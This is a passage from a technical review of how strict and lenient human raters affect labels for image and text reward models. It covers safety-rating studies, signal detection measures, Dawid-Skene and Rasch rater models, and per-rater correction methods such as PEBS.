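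The HPSv3 reward model predicts a mean and a spread for each picture's score, which allows for uncertain labels. The spread depends on the picture and its prompt, and the model has no term for the rater. Ma and colleagues don't mention rater identifiers when they describe how they collected the labels, and each training example consists of two pictures, a prompt and a preference.

*DyCoRM* (2026) describes a similar filter. Annotators write criteria for each pair of pictures, then compare the pictures on each criterion and overall. A label stays in the data only if more than 70% of the annotators agree. Each record contains the prompt, the pictures, the criteria and the resulting preference.

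With good/bad labels, a filter like this would remove the pictures that reveal the most about raters' thresholds. Suppose thresholds and perceptual noise each vary as much as quality does, and the average threshold equals the average quality. A 70% rule with a large panel would then discard about 54% of the pictures, all close to the average threshold. The remaining labels would look reliable, but they would still depend on the average threshold, because it determines which pictures reach 70% approval.

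Thresholds also affect comparisons when raters can declare a tie, since each rater has to decide how large a difference is worth reporting. The benchmark in *TIT-Score* (2025) uses 15 trained annotators per pair. A picture wins if it gets at least 10 votes, or if at least 8 annotators choose a side and at least 75% of them choose that picture. If six annotators choose one picture, two choose the other and seven call a tie, the first picture wins. If one of those six calls a tie instead, only seven annotators have chosen a side and the pair has no winner.

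In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of pictures. When two annotators both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time on average. When ties were counted as a third answer, kappa was only 0.49. Agreement of 83.8% would give a kappa of about 0.68 if the choices were evenly split, so different standards for calling a tie probably explain part of the low value.

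To test whether their method could tolerate unreliable labels, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of comparisons at random during reinforcement learning, a rate they considered typical of human disagreement, and found that training remained robust. Random reversals simulate lapses of attention but not a strict rater, whose deviations from other people's labels are mostly in the same direction.

### Who gets hired

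Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers on image generation. Of the 20 that included human evaluations, only four reported how many ratings each image received, and none reported agreement between raters.

Otani and colleagues also showed that the choice of raters can change the results. In a pilot study on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, annotators rated how real 100 generated pictures and 100 real photographs looked, from 1 (least real) to 5 (most real). The researchers repeated the task with four sets of entry requirements for annotators. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their averages.

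| Annotators | Median seconds per task | Generated pictures | Real photographs | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 | 4.30 |
| Experienced, in an English-speaking country | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 | 3.63 |
| The same, and passed a skills test | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 | 1.61 | 3.52 |
| Holders of the platform's "Masters" status | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 | 3.62 |

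The gap between a group's average ratings of real and generated pictures reflects how well the group tells them apart, and the midpoint between those averages reflects how generous it is. The least selective group was more generous and worse at telling the two apart. The Masters and the experienced annotators from English-speaking countries were about equally generous, but the Masters discriminated better. The gap and midpoint are only rough analogues of d′ and c, because averages don't measure spread and the most generous group's ratings were close to the top of the scale.

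The least selectively recruited raters rated the same generator more than a point higher than Masters did. They were also the fastest and had the lowest agreement, so inattention is a plausible reason for much of the difference.

For their main study, Otani and colleagues hired only Masters. Some of the 148 annotators still gave very high or very low scores on average. Because bad pictures can also cause a low average, Otani and colleagues adjusted each rating for the average rating of the same picture. This brought the annotators' averages closer together, although a few outliers remained, especially on how well pictures matched their captions. The researchers concluded that rater bias in their data was "not severe".

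That conclusion is reasonable for these annotators, but the adjustment makes bias look smaller than it is. Each picture had three ratings, so one third of its average came from the annotator being examined. If the adjustment subtracted that average, an annotator who always scored one point too low would appear to score only two thirds of a point too low. Otani and colleagues also cite high agreement as support, but Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.41 and 0.48 for the two questions. They had also hired from a group that agreed more than the others, so differences between annotators would probably be larger in a less selective project.

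In a further test, 60 people rated each of a small set of pictures that earlier annotators had disagreed about. For some pictures, the scores clustered around several different values, so an average would describe almost nobody's opinion.

### Who finds a picture harmful

In safety ratings, yes usually means "harmful", so a strict rater has a low threshold for saying yes.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study in this report of differences between groups of image raters. For its data set, DIVE, the researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age band and ethnicity. The main analysis covers 637 raters, who gave 31,980 responses to 1,000 generated pictures and their prompts. Each rater saw about 50 pictures, and about 32 people, from at least 20 of the 30 groups, rated each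 picture. Raters scored how harmful they found the picture, and how harmful they thought others would find it, from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful").

Agreement between raters was low, with an alpha of 0.24. Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately favoured pictures that divided trained safety raters, so agreement would probably be higher for more typical pictures.

On the personal question, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while the averages for the three age bands were almost identical. These differences are small compared with those between individuals. After adjustment for other characteristics, a randomly chosen Black rater would have a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater. If ratings were normally distributed with equal spread, that probability would put the two groups' averages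 about a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

Such a gap can still change the result for individual pictures. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pictures chosen for bias, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that everyone else would probably have passed. Women flagged between 9 and 14 additional pictures in each harm category (bias, sexual content and violence).

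The gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.43 on the personal question to 0.20 on the question about others, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Raters who simply prefer high numbers should give them on both questions, so this habit could explain at most about half of each gap on the personal question, unless people use the scale differently for the two questions.

DIVE also illustrates how quality checks can flag lenient raters as careless. Rastogi and colleagues included five harmless pictures as attention checks, but someone who always answers "not harmful" would pass these. They therefore also reviewed anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. However, a majority of the trained safety raters had considered 76% of the pictures safe. Someone who answered "not harmful" for all of these would do so about 38 times in 50 and be flagged. Flagged raters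 weren't automatically excluded, because reviewers also considered comments, timing and consistency. But a conscientious, lenient rater was still more likely to be reviewed than an equally conscientious rater with an average threshold.

### Measuring responsiveness to severity

A rater's average score shows how strict they are, but not whether they give higher scores to pictures with more severe violations. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) develops two measures of how well scores track severity.

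They compare a rater's scores with a yes/no reference, which can come from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. One measure, monotonic precision area (MPA), asks whether each step up the rater's scale makes it more likely that the reference calls a picture unsafe. The other, weighted recall area (WRA), asks whether unsafe pictures get higher scores than safe ones:

WRA = Σ P(score < s | safe) × P(score = s | unsafe)

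where the sum runs over all scores s. For a rater who answers only yes (harmful) or no, the two measures reduce to

MPA = P(unsafe | yes) − P(unsafe | no)

WRA = H × (1 − FA)

where H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate. Both measures therefore depend on the threshold as well as on d′. The table shows this for three hypothetical yes/no raters who all have a d′ of 1.5.

| | Strict about harm (c = −0.5) | Neutral (c = 0) | Lenient about harm (c = +0.5) |
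|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| WRA | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MPA, half the pictures unsafe | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| MPA, 10% of the pictures unsafe | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

When violations are rare, the lenient rater gets almost twice the strict rater's MPA, even though the two perceive the pictures equally well. The strict rater flags more safe pictures, so each of their "harmful" labels is weaker evidence of a violation. Someone who used MPA on a batch with few violations to find the most perceptive raters would tend to select lenient ones.

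Mishra and colleagues intend responsiveness to measure more than discrimination. They object that the area under the ROC curve doesn't reflect how much of the scale a person uses, so someone who gives only the highest and lowest scores can still do well. The objection is sensible if the goal is to collect finely graded scores. But because responsiveness also depends on scale use, a rater with low responsiveness doesn't necessarily have a low d′.

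The results also depend on which raters serve as the reference. When the method was applied to DIVE with trained raters as the reference, East Asian and Latinx groups had the lowest MPA, though their WRA was similar to that of other groups. When the rest of the crowd was the reference, Black groups had the lowest values on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, whereas the guidelines may cover them.

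A group can therefore look unresponsive because it is responding to something the reference leaves out. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups, but they recommend selecting the most responsive raters within each group. This could remove dissenting individuals who look unresponsive for the same reason.

### Error or value?

Developers and researchers may disagree about whether a reward model should learn a strict rater's standard or correct for it. Developers who filter labels by agreement treat the rater's deviation from other raters as an error, while researchers who study particular communities may want to measure it.

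The case for correcting labels is strongest when a question has a right answer. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks judgments of factual accuracy into small checks, such as whether a picture shows a lens bending light correctly. Five annotators made 288 such checks and were unanimous on 83% of them, with an alpha of 0.77. Someone who disagrees about how a lens works is probably mistaken, and correcting that label doesn't discard a legitimate opinion.

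Correction also makes sense when a threshold varies for reasons the rater wouldn't endorse, such as tiredness at the end of a shift. The dot experiments showed that people's standards can shift because a category has become rare. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that research on annotator bias has mostly dealt with people's stable characteristics, not with such changes within one person.

But a threshold can also express a considered view about how bad each kind of error is. People targeted by a stereotype, for example, may have good reason to think that missing a harmful picture is worse than flagging a harmless one. If a developer keeps only labels that 70% of raters agree on, a minority that makes up 20% of the panel can never determine a label by itself, however consistent its members are.

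*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes reward-like models for three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. In each organisation, a designated representative worked with members to collect 400 photographs that show how the community wants to be seen, then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers planned 300 ratings per community and treated the representative as having authority to speak for it. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of blind students in education and at work, as well as correctly drawn braille displays.

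The resulting models matched the communities' ratings significantly better than standard automatic measures did. Those ratings came from one representative per community, so the test shows that a model can learn one person's standard, but not how many other members share it. A personal quirk and a shared value would produce the same labels. When one representative rated some pictures again, the researchers judged the two sets of ratings reasonably coherent, though not identical.

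More data could help to separate the two. Useful comparisons include:

- *Harmless pictures.* A rater who is careless or always uses high numbers will also flag some of these. A rater with a specific concern won't.
- *Different kinds of content.* Strictness about one subject suggests a particular concern, while equal strictness about everything could be a general habit. In DIVE, the differences between ethnic groups were clearest for bias, whereas women flagged more pictures than men in every category.
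- *Repeated ratings.* A considered standard should survive a break, a new session and a different mix of pictures. Stability isn't sufficient, because habits can be stable too.
- *Information about the task.* If raters relax once they learn how rare violations are or what the labels are for, their strictness came partly from a mistaken belief. If they remain strict, a difference in values is more likely.
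- *Reasons.* A comment can show whether a rater noticed a stereotype or misread the picture.

*Just a strange pic* (2025) analyzed comments from an image safety task and found that annotators were more likely to comment when they saw a harm than when they saw none. Some annotators also commented far more than others. Comments may therefore explain strict ratings better than lenient ones, even though lenient raters are just as likely to have reasons.

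None of these tests can settle whose values a reward model should follow. If two groups fully understand the task and still disagree about how much harm is acceptable, a single score must favour one group or compromise between them. Correcting the thresholds statistically would still involve that choice, but would make it harder to see.

DIVE gives some support to both sides. The gaps between groups vary with the kind of harm and shrink when people judge for others, which is hard to explain by carelessness or scale use alone. But most of the variation is between individuals within groups, and the group comparisons can't show how much of that variation comes from values.

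### What most data sets leave out

Researchers can compare raters' thresholds directly only if they know who gave each label and several people labelled the same pictures. Many data sets lack one of these. Sun and colleagues had only one pathologist for the labelling round. Ma and colleagues had many annotators per pair, but reduced their votes to a single preference for training.

Text data have the same problem. *Whose Gold?* set out to compare groups of annotators in four collections but could use only two. In PRISM, each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, without annotator identities.

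Even if raters saw different pictures, knowing who gave each rating is somewhat useful when the pictures were assigned at random, because each rater's average then reflects a similar mix. A person whose true yes-rate is 50% will, in 95% of cases, say yes to between 36% and 64% of a random batch of 50. Fifty pictures per rater, as in DIVE, are therefore enough to compare large groups but not to measure most individuals' thresholds precisely.

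A small study can avoid much of this uncertainty if everyone rates the same pictures. For *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes in generated images, twelve student volunteers each rated the same 300 pictures from 0 to 5. Differences between their average ratings therefore can't be due to differences in the pictures they saw. But the volunteers all came from one research group, so their ratings can't be used to determine how standards differ in the wider population.

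## Can thresholds be estimated without knowing the right answers?

Labels alone can show that one rater is stricter than another, but not whether either is too strict. The comparison requires the two to have rated some of the same pictures, or to be linked through pictures they share with other raters. Several models, some decades old, estimate raters' thresholds and item quality together. Most of the evidence on whether these estimates improve reward models comes from text.

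### What the labels settle

Suppose that two people rate pictures from 1 to 5 and have only picture C in common.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 3 | – | 2 |
| Lenient rater | – | 4 | 4 |
| Plain average | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average after correction | 4 | 3 | 3 |

B has the highest raw average, but the lenient rater gave C two points more than the strict rater did. If that gap is constant, we can add one point to each of the strict rater's scores and subtract one from each of the lenient rater's, and A then scores highest. Without C, we couldn't tell whether B was the better picture or just had the lenient rater.

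Splitting the two points evenly was arbitrary. Adding both points to the strict rater's scores would give 5, 4 and 4, with the same differences between pictures. Yes/no labels can't determine the overall level of quality either, because they depend only on the difference between quality and threshold.

The usual solution is to require the raters' biases to average zero. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, justify this by noting that bias is relative, so saying everyone is positively biased is the same as saying no one is. They add that the rule assumes the raters are typical as a group. If a team hires only experts who mark harshly, every quality estimate will be too low by the same amount, and no one can detect this from the ratings alone. Researchers can instead set the level with an anchor item of agreed quality.

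One reference point fixes the whole scale only if all the raters are linked by pictures they have labelled in common, either directly or through a chain of other raters. If the raters form two groups with no pictures in common, each group's scale has its own unknown constant, and we can't compare the two groups.

Comparisons between two raters are also less precise when only a long chain of other raters connects them. If each rating has random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the estimated gap between two raters who share five pictures has a standard error of 0.44. For two raters connected by a chain of four links, each with five shared pictures, the standard error is 0.89.

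All of this assumes a rater is equally strict about everything. If the strict rater above is harsh only about miscounted objects, and picture C has a miscount, the correction will wrongly raise that rater's scores for colour and style as well.

### Error rates from patterns of agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key. Their model assumes that each item has a true class, such as good or bad, and that each rater has some probability of choosing each label for items in each class. With two classes and yes/no labels, these probabilities reduce to the rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate, which can be used to calculate d′ and c.

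The information comes from how often raters agree. *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations* (2020) points out the key assumption, which is that raters' labels are independent once the true class is given. Under that assumption, the covariance between two raters' labels, a measure of how much more often they say yes together than chance would predict, is

cov₁₂ = p(1 − p) × (H₁ − FA₁) × (H₂ − FA₂)

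where p is the prevalence. A third rater gives two more covariances, and combining all three isolates the first rater:

cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃ = p(1 − p) × (H₁ − FA₁)²

Suppose the lenient, neutral and strict raters each have a d′ of 1.5, and half the pictures in a batch are good. The covariance is 0.067 between the lenient and neutral raters, 0.061 between the lenient and strict, and 0.067 between the neutral and strict. For the lenient rater, the formula gives 0.061. Dividing by p(1 − p), which is 0.25, and taking the square root gives a gap of 0.49 between hit rate and false-alarm rate. The lenient rater says yes to 65% of the pictures, so the hit rate must be 0.89 and the false-alarm rate 0.40. Both rates are correct, and we found them without knowing which pictures were good.

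The example took the prevalence as known. In practice, analysts have to estimate it from how often all three raters say yes to the same picture, so the method needs at least three labels for some pictures. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes and no, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, as many as there are unknowns (three hit rates, three false-alarm rates and the prevalence). With only two labels per picture, many combinations of prevalence and error rates fit equally well, however many raters there are in total. Even with three labels, the model fits the data just as well if "good" and "bad" are swapped, so analysts have to assume that most raters do better than chance.

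For larger data sets, Dawid and Skene used the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with a guess at each item's true class, such as the majority vote, and calculates every rater's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is good, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

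The weakest assumption is that raters make errors independently. The English mammogram readers shared far more false alarms than independent errors would have produced. When raters share errors, the model overestimates their skill. Suppose that the lenient and neutral raters overlook the same flaws, which adds 0.03 to their covariance, and that the prevalence is still known to be 50%. The neutral rater's estimated gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate then rises from 0.55 to 0.66. The strict rater's falls from 0.49 to 0.41, which makes the only rater who didn't share the errors look the least skilled.

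The idea of a true class also fits poorly when quality is a matter of degree. The model then places the boundary where the labels divide most cleanly, which depends on the raters. If the raters are uniformly strict, the model will produce a strict definition of "good" and low estimated error rates.

*The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues) builds signal detection theory into a model for labelling images. Each image has a position on a scale of evidence. Each annotator perceives that position with some noise and says yes if the perceived position exceeds a personal threshold. The model estimates d′ and a threshold for every annotator, as well as how ambiguous each image is. It fixes the zero point by assuming that positives and negatives are equally common and centre on +1 and −1. In a fuller version, the evidence has several dimensions, which annotators can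 weigh differently. For example, one annotator may care about the number of dogs and another about their colour.

To test the model, Welinder and colleagues collected 40 labels for each of 200 photographs of two similar-looking songbirds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. Their model identified the species more accurately than majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model, or GLAD, which accounts for annotators' skill and images' difficulty but not for thresholds. In simulations, GLAD did worse than majority voting when annotators' thresholds varied widely. Dawid and Skene's model did worse as the share of difficult images grew, because it treats all positives as equally easy to recognise.

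### Severity on a common scale

Psychologists who study exams and interviews face the same problem with strict and lenient examiners. Their most widely used tool is the many-facet Rasch model, an extension of work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to ratings of hate speech, a text task. In the notation used so far, the model is

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = s − b − t − h_k

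P(k) is the probability that a rater gives an item a score of k on some question, s is the item's latent quality (or, in their case, its hatefulness), b is the difficulty of the question, t is the rater's severity, and h_k is the extra hurdle for moving from k − 1 to k. With one yes/no question, b and h_k can be absorbed into the severity, which leaves

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = s − t

This is the threshold formula with logistic noise in place of normal noise, so severity and threshold are the same thing. If one rater's severity is one unit higher than another's, the stricter rater's odds of saying yes are lower by a factor of about 2.7 for every item. If the stricter rater passes a picture 50% of the time, the more lenient rater passes it 73% of the time, and if the stricter rater passes it 10% of the time, the more lenient rater passes it 23% of the time.

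The hate-speech data contain 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, so most annotators saw only a tiny part of the collection. But a set of 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 annotations, connects the raters and was the basis for the original scale. Once analysts have estimated the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties, they can hold those estimates fixed and place new raters on the same scale by estimating little more than each rater's severity. Sachdeva and Boudol did this with AI raters.

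They also fitted a separate scale to the AI ratings alone. To compare the two scales, they had to shift one until a single question, about the comment's sentiment, had the same difficulty on both. This link is fragile because anything unusual about how either group answered that question would also shift the difficulty of every other question.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) notes that the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent and that rater models typically treat a person's severity as constant from one case to the next. But radiologists differ in skill, and mammogram readers recall fewer women as a session goes on. A constant-severity model fitted to a reader who becomes stricter would use the reader's average severity throughout and underestimate how suspicious the later scans looked.

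The extended model of Mignemi and colleagues lets raters differ in consistency and lets a rater be unusually harsh towards a particular case. It also lets a rating depend on the previous case, and lets a rater's ability to discriminate change gradually over the sequence. They applied it to an experiment on smell that recorded the order of the odours. These refinements need more data about each rater, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference data for language models do not reliably include even rater identifiers.

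Even a simple Rasch analysis can reveal more than a rater's overall strictness. *VetScore* (2026) analyzed ratings of how harmful errors in written veterinary advice could be, using a Rasch model with separate thresholds for each annotator. Most annotators were similarly sensitive to harm, but one was an outlier who also agreed less with several of the others. Another had two thresholds in the wrong order, so one of the scores was never that person's most likely choice.

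### Correcting outliers instead of discarding them

Researchers who test video quality have long asked viewers to score compressed clips, and have long worried about unreliable viewers. Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, proposed a model that corrects such viewers instead of removing them. It includes a term for clips that are inherently hard to judge, such as ripples on dark water. Li and colleagues later dropped that term, which made the estimates more stable:

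score = true quality + rater bias + rater inconsistency × ε

Here ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. A strict viewer has a negative bias, and an inattentive viewer has a large inconsistency.

The fitting procedure starts with each clip's average score as the estimate of its quality. It then calculates each viewer's bias as the average gap between their scores and the current quality estimates, and their inconsistency as the spread of those gaps after subtracting the bias. Next, it recalculates each clip's quality as an average of the bias-corrected scores, weighted by 1/(inconsistency)², and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

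If every viewer has scored every clip, subtracting each viewer's bias shifts all the clips' scores by the same amount, so only the weights can change the ranking. Bias correction changes the ranking when viewers have seen different clips, which is also when different thresholds can distort a reward model.

The usual alternative is to reject outliers. Under BT.500, an international standard for television tests, analysts count how often a viewer's score is far from the average for a clip. They reject the viewer if this happens for at least 5% of clips and the extreme scores are fairly evenly divided between high and low. A consistently harsh viewer's extreme scores are nearly all low, so the viewer is not rejected and the bias stays in the data.

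In one Netflix data set, a software fault had shuffled four viewers' scores. BT.500 rejected only three of these viewers. Li and colleagues' model estimated a very large inconsistency for all four and so gave their scores little weight.

Across 22 data sets, the model fitted the scores better than plain averages, BT.500, or a second standard that subtracts bias, even with a penalty for its extra parameters. It also gave the narrowest confidence intervals. In the data set with the shuffled scores, its average interval was 0.44 wide, compared with 0.62 for plain averages and 0.54 for BT.500, but a more cautious formula that lets the uncertainty vary between clips gave 0.57.

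Because nobody knows the true quality of these clips, Li and colleagues tested robustness by shuffling some viewers' scores and checking how far each method's estimates moved from its own results on the intact data. Their model's estimates moved much less. This is good evidence of stability, but a stable method can still be wrong by a constant amount.

### Making the threshold cancel

A property of the Rasch model makes it possible to compare two pictures without estimating anyone's threshold. Suppose one rater with threshold t labels pictures A and B, and the labels are independent given the pictures' qualities. In the logistic model,

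P(yes to A) = exp(s_A − t) / [1 + exp(s_A − t)]

P(no to A) = 1 / [1 + exp(s_A − t)]

and likewise for B. Multiplying gives the two ways in which the rater can approve exactly one picture:

P(yes to A, no to B) = exp(s_A − t) / D

P(no to A, yes to B) = exp(s_B − t) / D

where D = [1 + exp(s_A − t)] × [1 + exp(s_B − t)] in both cases. Dividing the first probability by the second removes D and t and leaves exp(s_A − s_B). So if the rater said yes to exactly one of the two pictures, the chance that it was A is

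1 / [1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))]

The threshold cancels, which leaves the Bradley–Terry formula for pairwise comparisons. A developer could therefore take good/bad labels, find pairs of pictures that the same rater labelled differently, and train a reward model on them as if the rater had preferred the picture labelled good. This works for any mix of strict and lenient raters, even if they chose which pictures to label.

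This method can't use pairs in which the rater approves both pictures or neither. If A is better than B by one unit and the threshold lies midway between them, the rater labels them differently 53% of the time. If the threshold is three units above the midpoint, that falls to 10%. In both cases, A is the approved picture in 73% of the usable pairs. Very strict raters therefore don't distort the comparison, but they provide few usable pairs. Because the threshold cancels out, the method also can't estimate where "good" begins.

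The same calculation works with the roles reversed. If two raters label the same picture and exactly one of them says yes, the picture's quality cancels, and the chance that the lenient rater was the one who said yes is

1 / [1 + exp(−(t_strict − t_lenient))]

Suppose two raters judge the same 200 pictures. The lenient rater alone approves 60, and the strict rater alone approves 15. We can estimate the gap between their thresholds without knowing the quality of any picture. The estimate is ln(60/15) = 1.39, with a standard error of 0.29.

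Thresholds cancel exactly only if the noise is logistic. If it is normally distributed with the same spread for all raters, the better picture still wins most of the usable pairs, but the margin depends on the threshold. For example, if picture A is better than picture B by one standard deviation of the noise, A wins 83% of usable pairs when the threshold is midway between the two pictures and 92% when it is two standard deviations higher. Differences in skill don't cancel either, because a noisier rater's pairs imply a smaller gap in quality, though in the right direction.

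The threshold must also stay the same between the two labels. If a rater becomes stricter after labelling A, B will look worse than it is, so the two labels should come from the same session. Lee and colleagues collected labels for three pictures from the same prompt at a time, which would suit this approach well.

### Does correction improve the reward?

PEBS, or per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, is the most extensive test of correcting raters' scales for a reward model, and all of it uses text. For each rater, Raj fits a straight line that converts the reward model's score into the rating that this particular person would give:

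rating = slope × reward + offset + noise

The offset captures how generous the person is, and the slope captures how strongly the person's ratings respond to the reward. A line based on a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each rater's slope and offset toward the average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

ω = (variance between raters) / (variance between raters + sampling variance of this rater's estimate)

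The main data set, PRISM, contains conversations with chatbots whose responses people rated from 0 to 100. Raj's variance estimates imply keeping roughly 56% of a rater's own offset when that person has given 6 ratings, and about 81% when they have given 20. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting held-out ratings by 1,394 people.

| Conversion from reward to rating | Error in points |
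|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| Same line for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Separate line with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduces the error by 8.58% compared with using the same line for everyone. The reduction is 7.55% when the test uses each person's later ratings and 5.88% when it uses a conversation left out of the fit. PEBS does better than the common line once it has five ratings from a person, but worse with about three. It improved predictions for 72% of raters and worsened them for 28%.

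The share of response pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 0.683, since stretching and shifting a rater's scale can't change the order. The correction also left the reward model unchanged, so PEBS predicted a known rater's scores more accurately but didn't improve at telling which response was better.

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the reward model. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and Raj found that this gain persisted even when the rewards were scrambled so that they carried no information about the responses. An offset lets the model predict that someone who usually gives 80s will give another 80. The slopes add about one percentage point, and only that part of the improvement requires informative rewards.

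#### Strict rater or poor responses?

No two PRISM participants rated the same conversations, so they can be compared only through the reward model's estimates of how good the responses each person rated were. The model is poorly suited to this because Raj trained it on preferences between pairs of responses to the same prompt, which leave an unknown constant in the rewards for each prompt. The training also included a penalty that keeps rewards centred.

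Suppose one participant asks difficult questions and gets consistently poor answers, while another asks easy questions and marks harshly. Both will give low ratings and get a low offset. The cause hardly matters for predicting a person's next rating, but it matters a lot for cleaning up training labels, because removing the first participant's offset would hide the fact that the answers were bad.

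Raj's second data set, PluriHarms, avoids this problem. In it, 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, giving 15,000 ratings, so differences between people's averages can't come from the prompts. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66% there, which is better evidence that the method captures real differences between raters. Oddly, correcting only offsets or only slopes made the predictions worse than using the same line for everyone, and only correcting both helped.

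People's offsets and slopes were only weakly related to their demographics. Of six characteristics in PRISM, including age, education and politics, only gender was clearly linked to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Correcting by demographic group would therefore miss nearly all the differences. But shrinkage treats people with few ratings as close to average, and Raj warns that if these people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, the method will mute their views.

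#### Other models and further training

On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS helped with all three reward models that Raj tried. The mixed results come from HelpSteer2, which has no rater identities. There Raj treated five scoring dimensions, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. The error fell by 42% with one base model but rose by 171% and 110% with two others, and a fourth result was inconclusive. These failures show that the procedure can greatly increase error when the underlying reward model is poor, but they provide little evidence about correcting human raters, because a scoring dimension isn't a person with a threshold.

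Two further experiments test more directly whether correction improves a trained model. In the small reinforcement learning test, only the corrected reward avoided collapse. But for any one rater, the correction only rescales the reward, which has much the same effect as changing the penalty for departing from the original model. Comparing the corrected reward with one rescaled by the same factor for all raters would help show whether information about individual raters made the difference.

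In the other experiment, Raj used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and then trained new language models on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training set rose by about 9 percentage points for one model and 13 for another. This is the largest benefit in the study. However, the correction can't change which of two responses scores higher for a given rater, so at least part of the benefit may come from replacing human labels with a reward model's more consistent ones.

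#### Learning rewards and raters together

PEBS corrects ratings after the reward model is finished. The alternative is to put the rater into the training itself. For yes/no labels, the reward model's output r(x) would take the place of s in the Rasch formula:

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = r(x) − t_j

Training would then adjust the reward model and every rater's threshold t_j at the same time. *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations* cites earlier evidence that this works better than first estimating the true labels and then training a model on them. Joint training also makes it possible to compare the thresholds of raters who have no pictures in common, as long as they have labelled similar ones. But if all the fans of an art style are lenient and nobody else rates it, the model can attribute the high scores equally well to the style or to the fans' leniency.

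Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested joint learning on pictures, though with comparisons instead of yes/no labels. In their model,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_j × (r(A) − r(B)))

where β_j is the reliability of worker j. It is 1 for a good worker, 0 for someone who guesses, and −1 for someone who systematically gives the wrong answer. The data leave both the zero point and the scale of the rewards open, since doubling every reward and halving every β_j changes nothing. Shejole and colleagues therefore centre the rewards and fix their spread.

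Shejole and colleagues used about 250,000 judgments by 4,091 workers of which of two faces looked older, and checked the results against the people's real ages. Accounting for workers' reliability raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%, probably because the data's collectors had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the standard Bradley–Terry model performed substantially worse, while models that estimated reliability declined much less.

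Reliability is closer to d′ than to a threshold, so the experiment shows that detecting careless workers is useful, but not that correcting for strict ones is. It also estimated a separate score for each of 9,150 photographs, whereas a reward model has to score pictures that nobody has rated.

### The evidence from visual reward models

None of the studies reviewed here corrected human raters' thresholds and then measured whether a visual reward model improved. Developers more often screen their raters. *Z-Reward* (2026), which presents a reward model for generated images, included annotators' data in the training set only if their accuracy in an audit exceeded a preset level.

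Screening raters for accuracy does little to remove differences in threshold. If half the pictures are good and d′ is 1.5, a neutral rater is right 77% of the time. A very strict rater with the same d′ and a c of +1 approves only 22% of the pictures but is still right 68% of the time. An accuracy cutoff low enough to admit most neutral raters with a slightly lower d′ would also admit this strict rater.

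The closest visual test corrected an AI annotator's scores. In *R²LR*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model to judge image edits on four things, including whether an edit followed the instruction and left the rest of the picture alone. An AI model scored 300,000 edited pictures from 0 to 5 on each. People scored 20,000 of the same pictures, and the researchers used those scores to learn how the AI's scores deviated.

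Their method extends Dawid and Skene's. It estimates the probability of each AI score given the human score, allows these probabilities to vary with the editing instruction, and models pure guesses separately. After fitting the model with EM, the method replaces each AI score with the best estimate of the score a person would have given.

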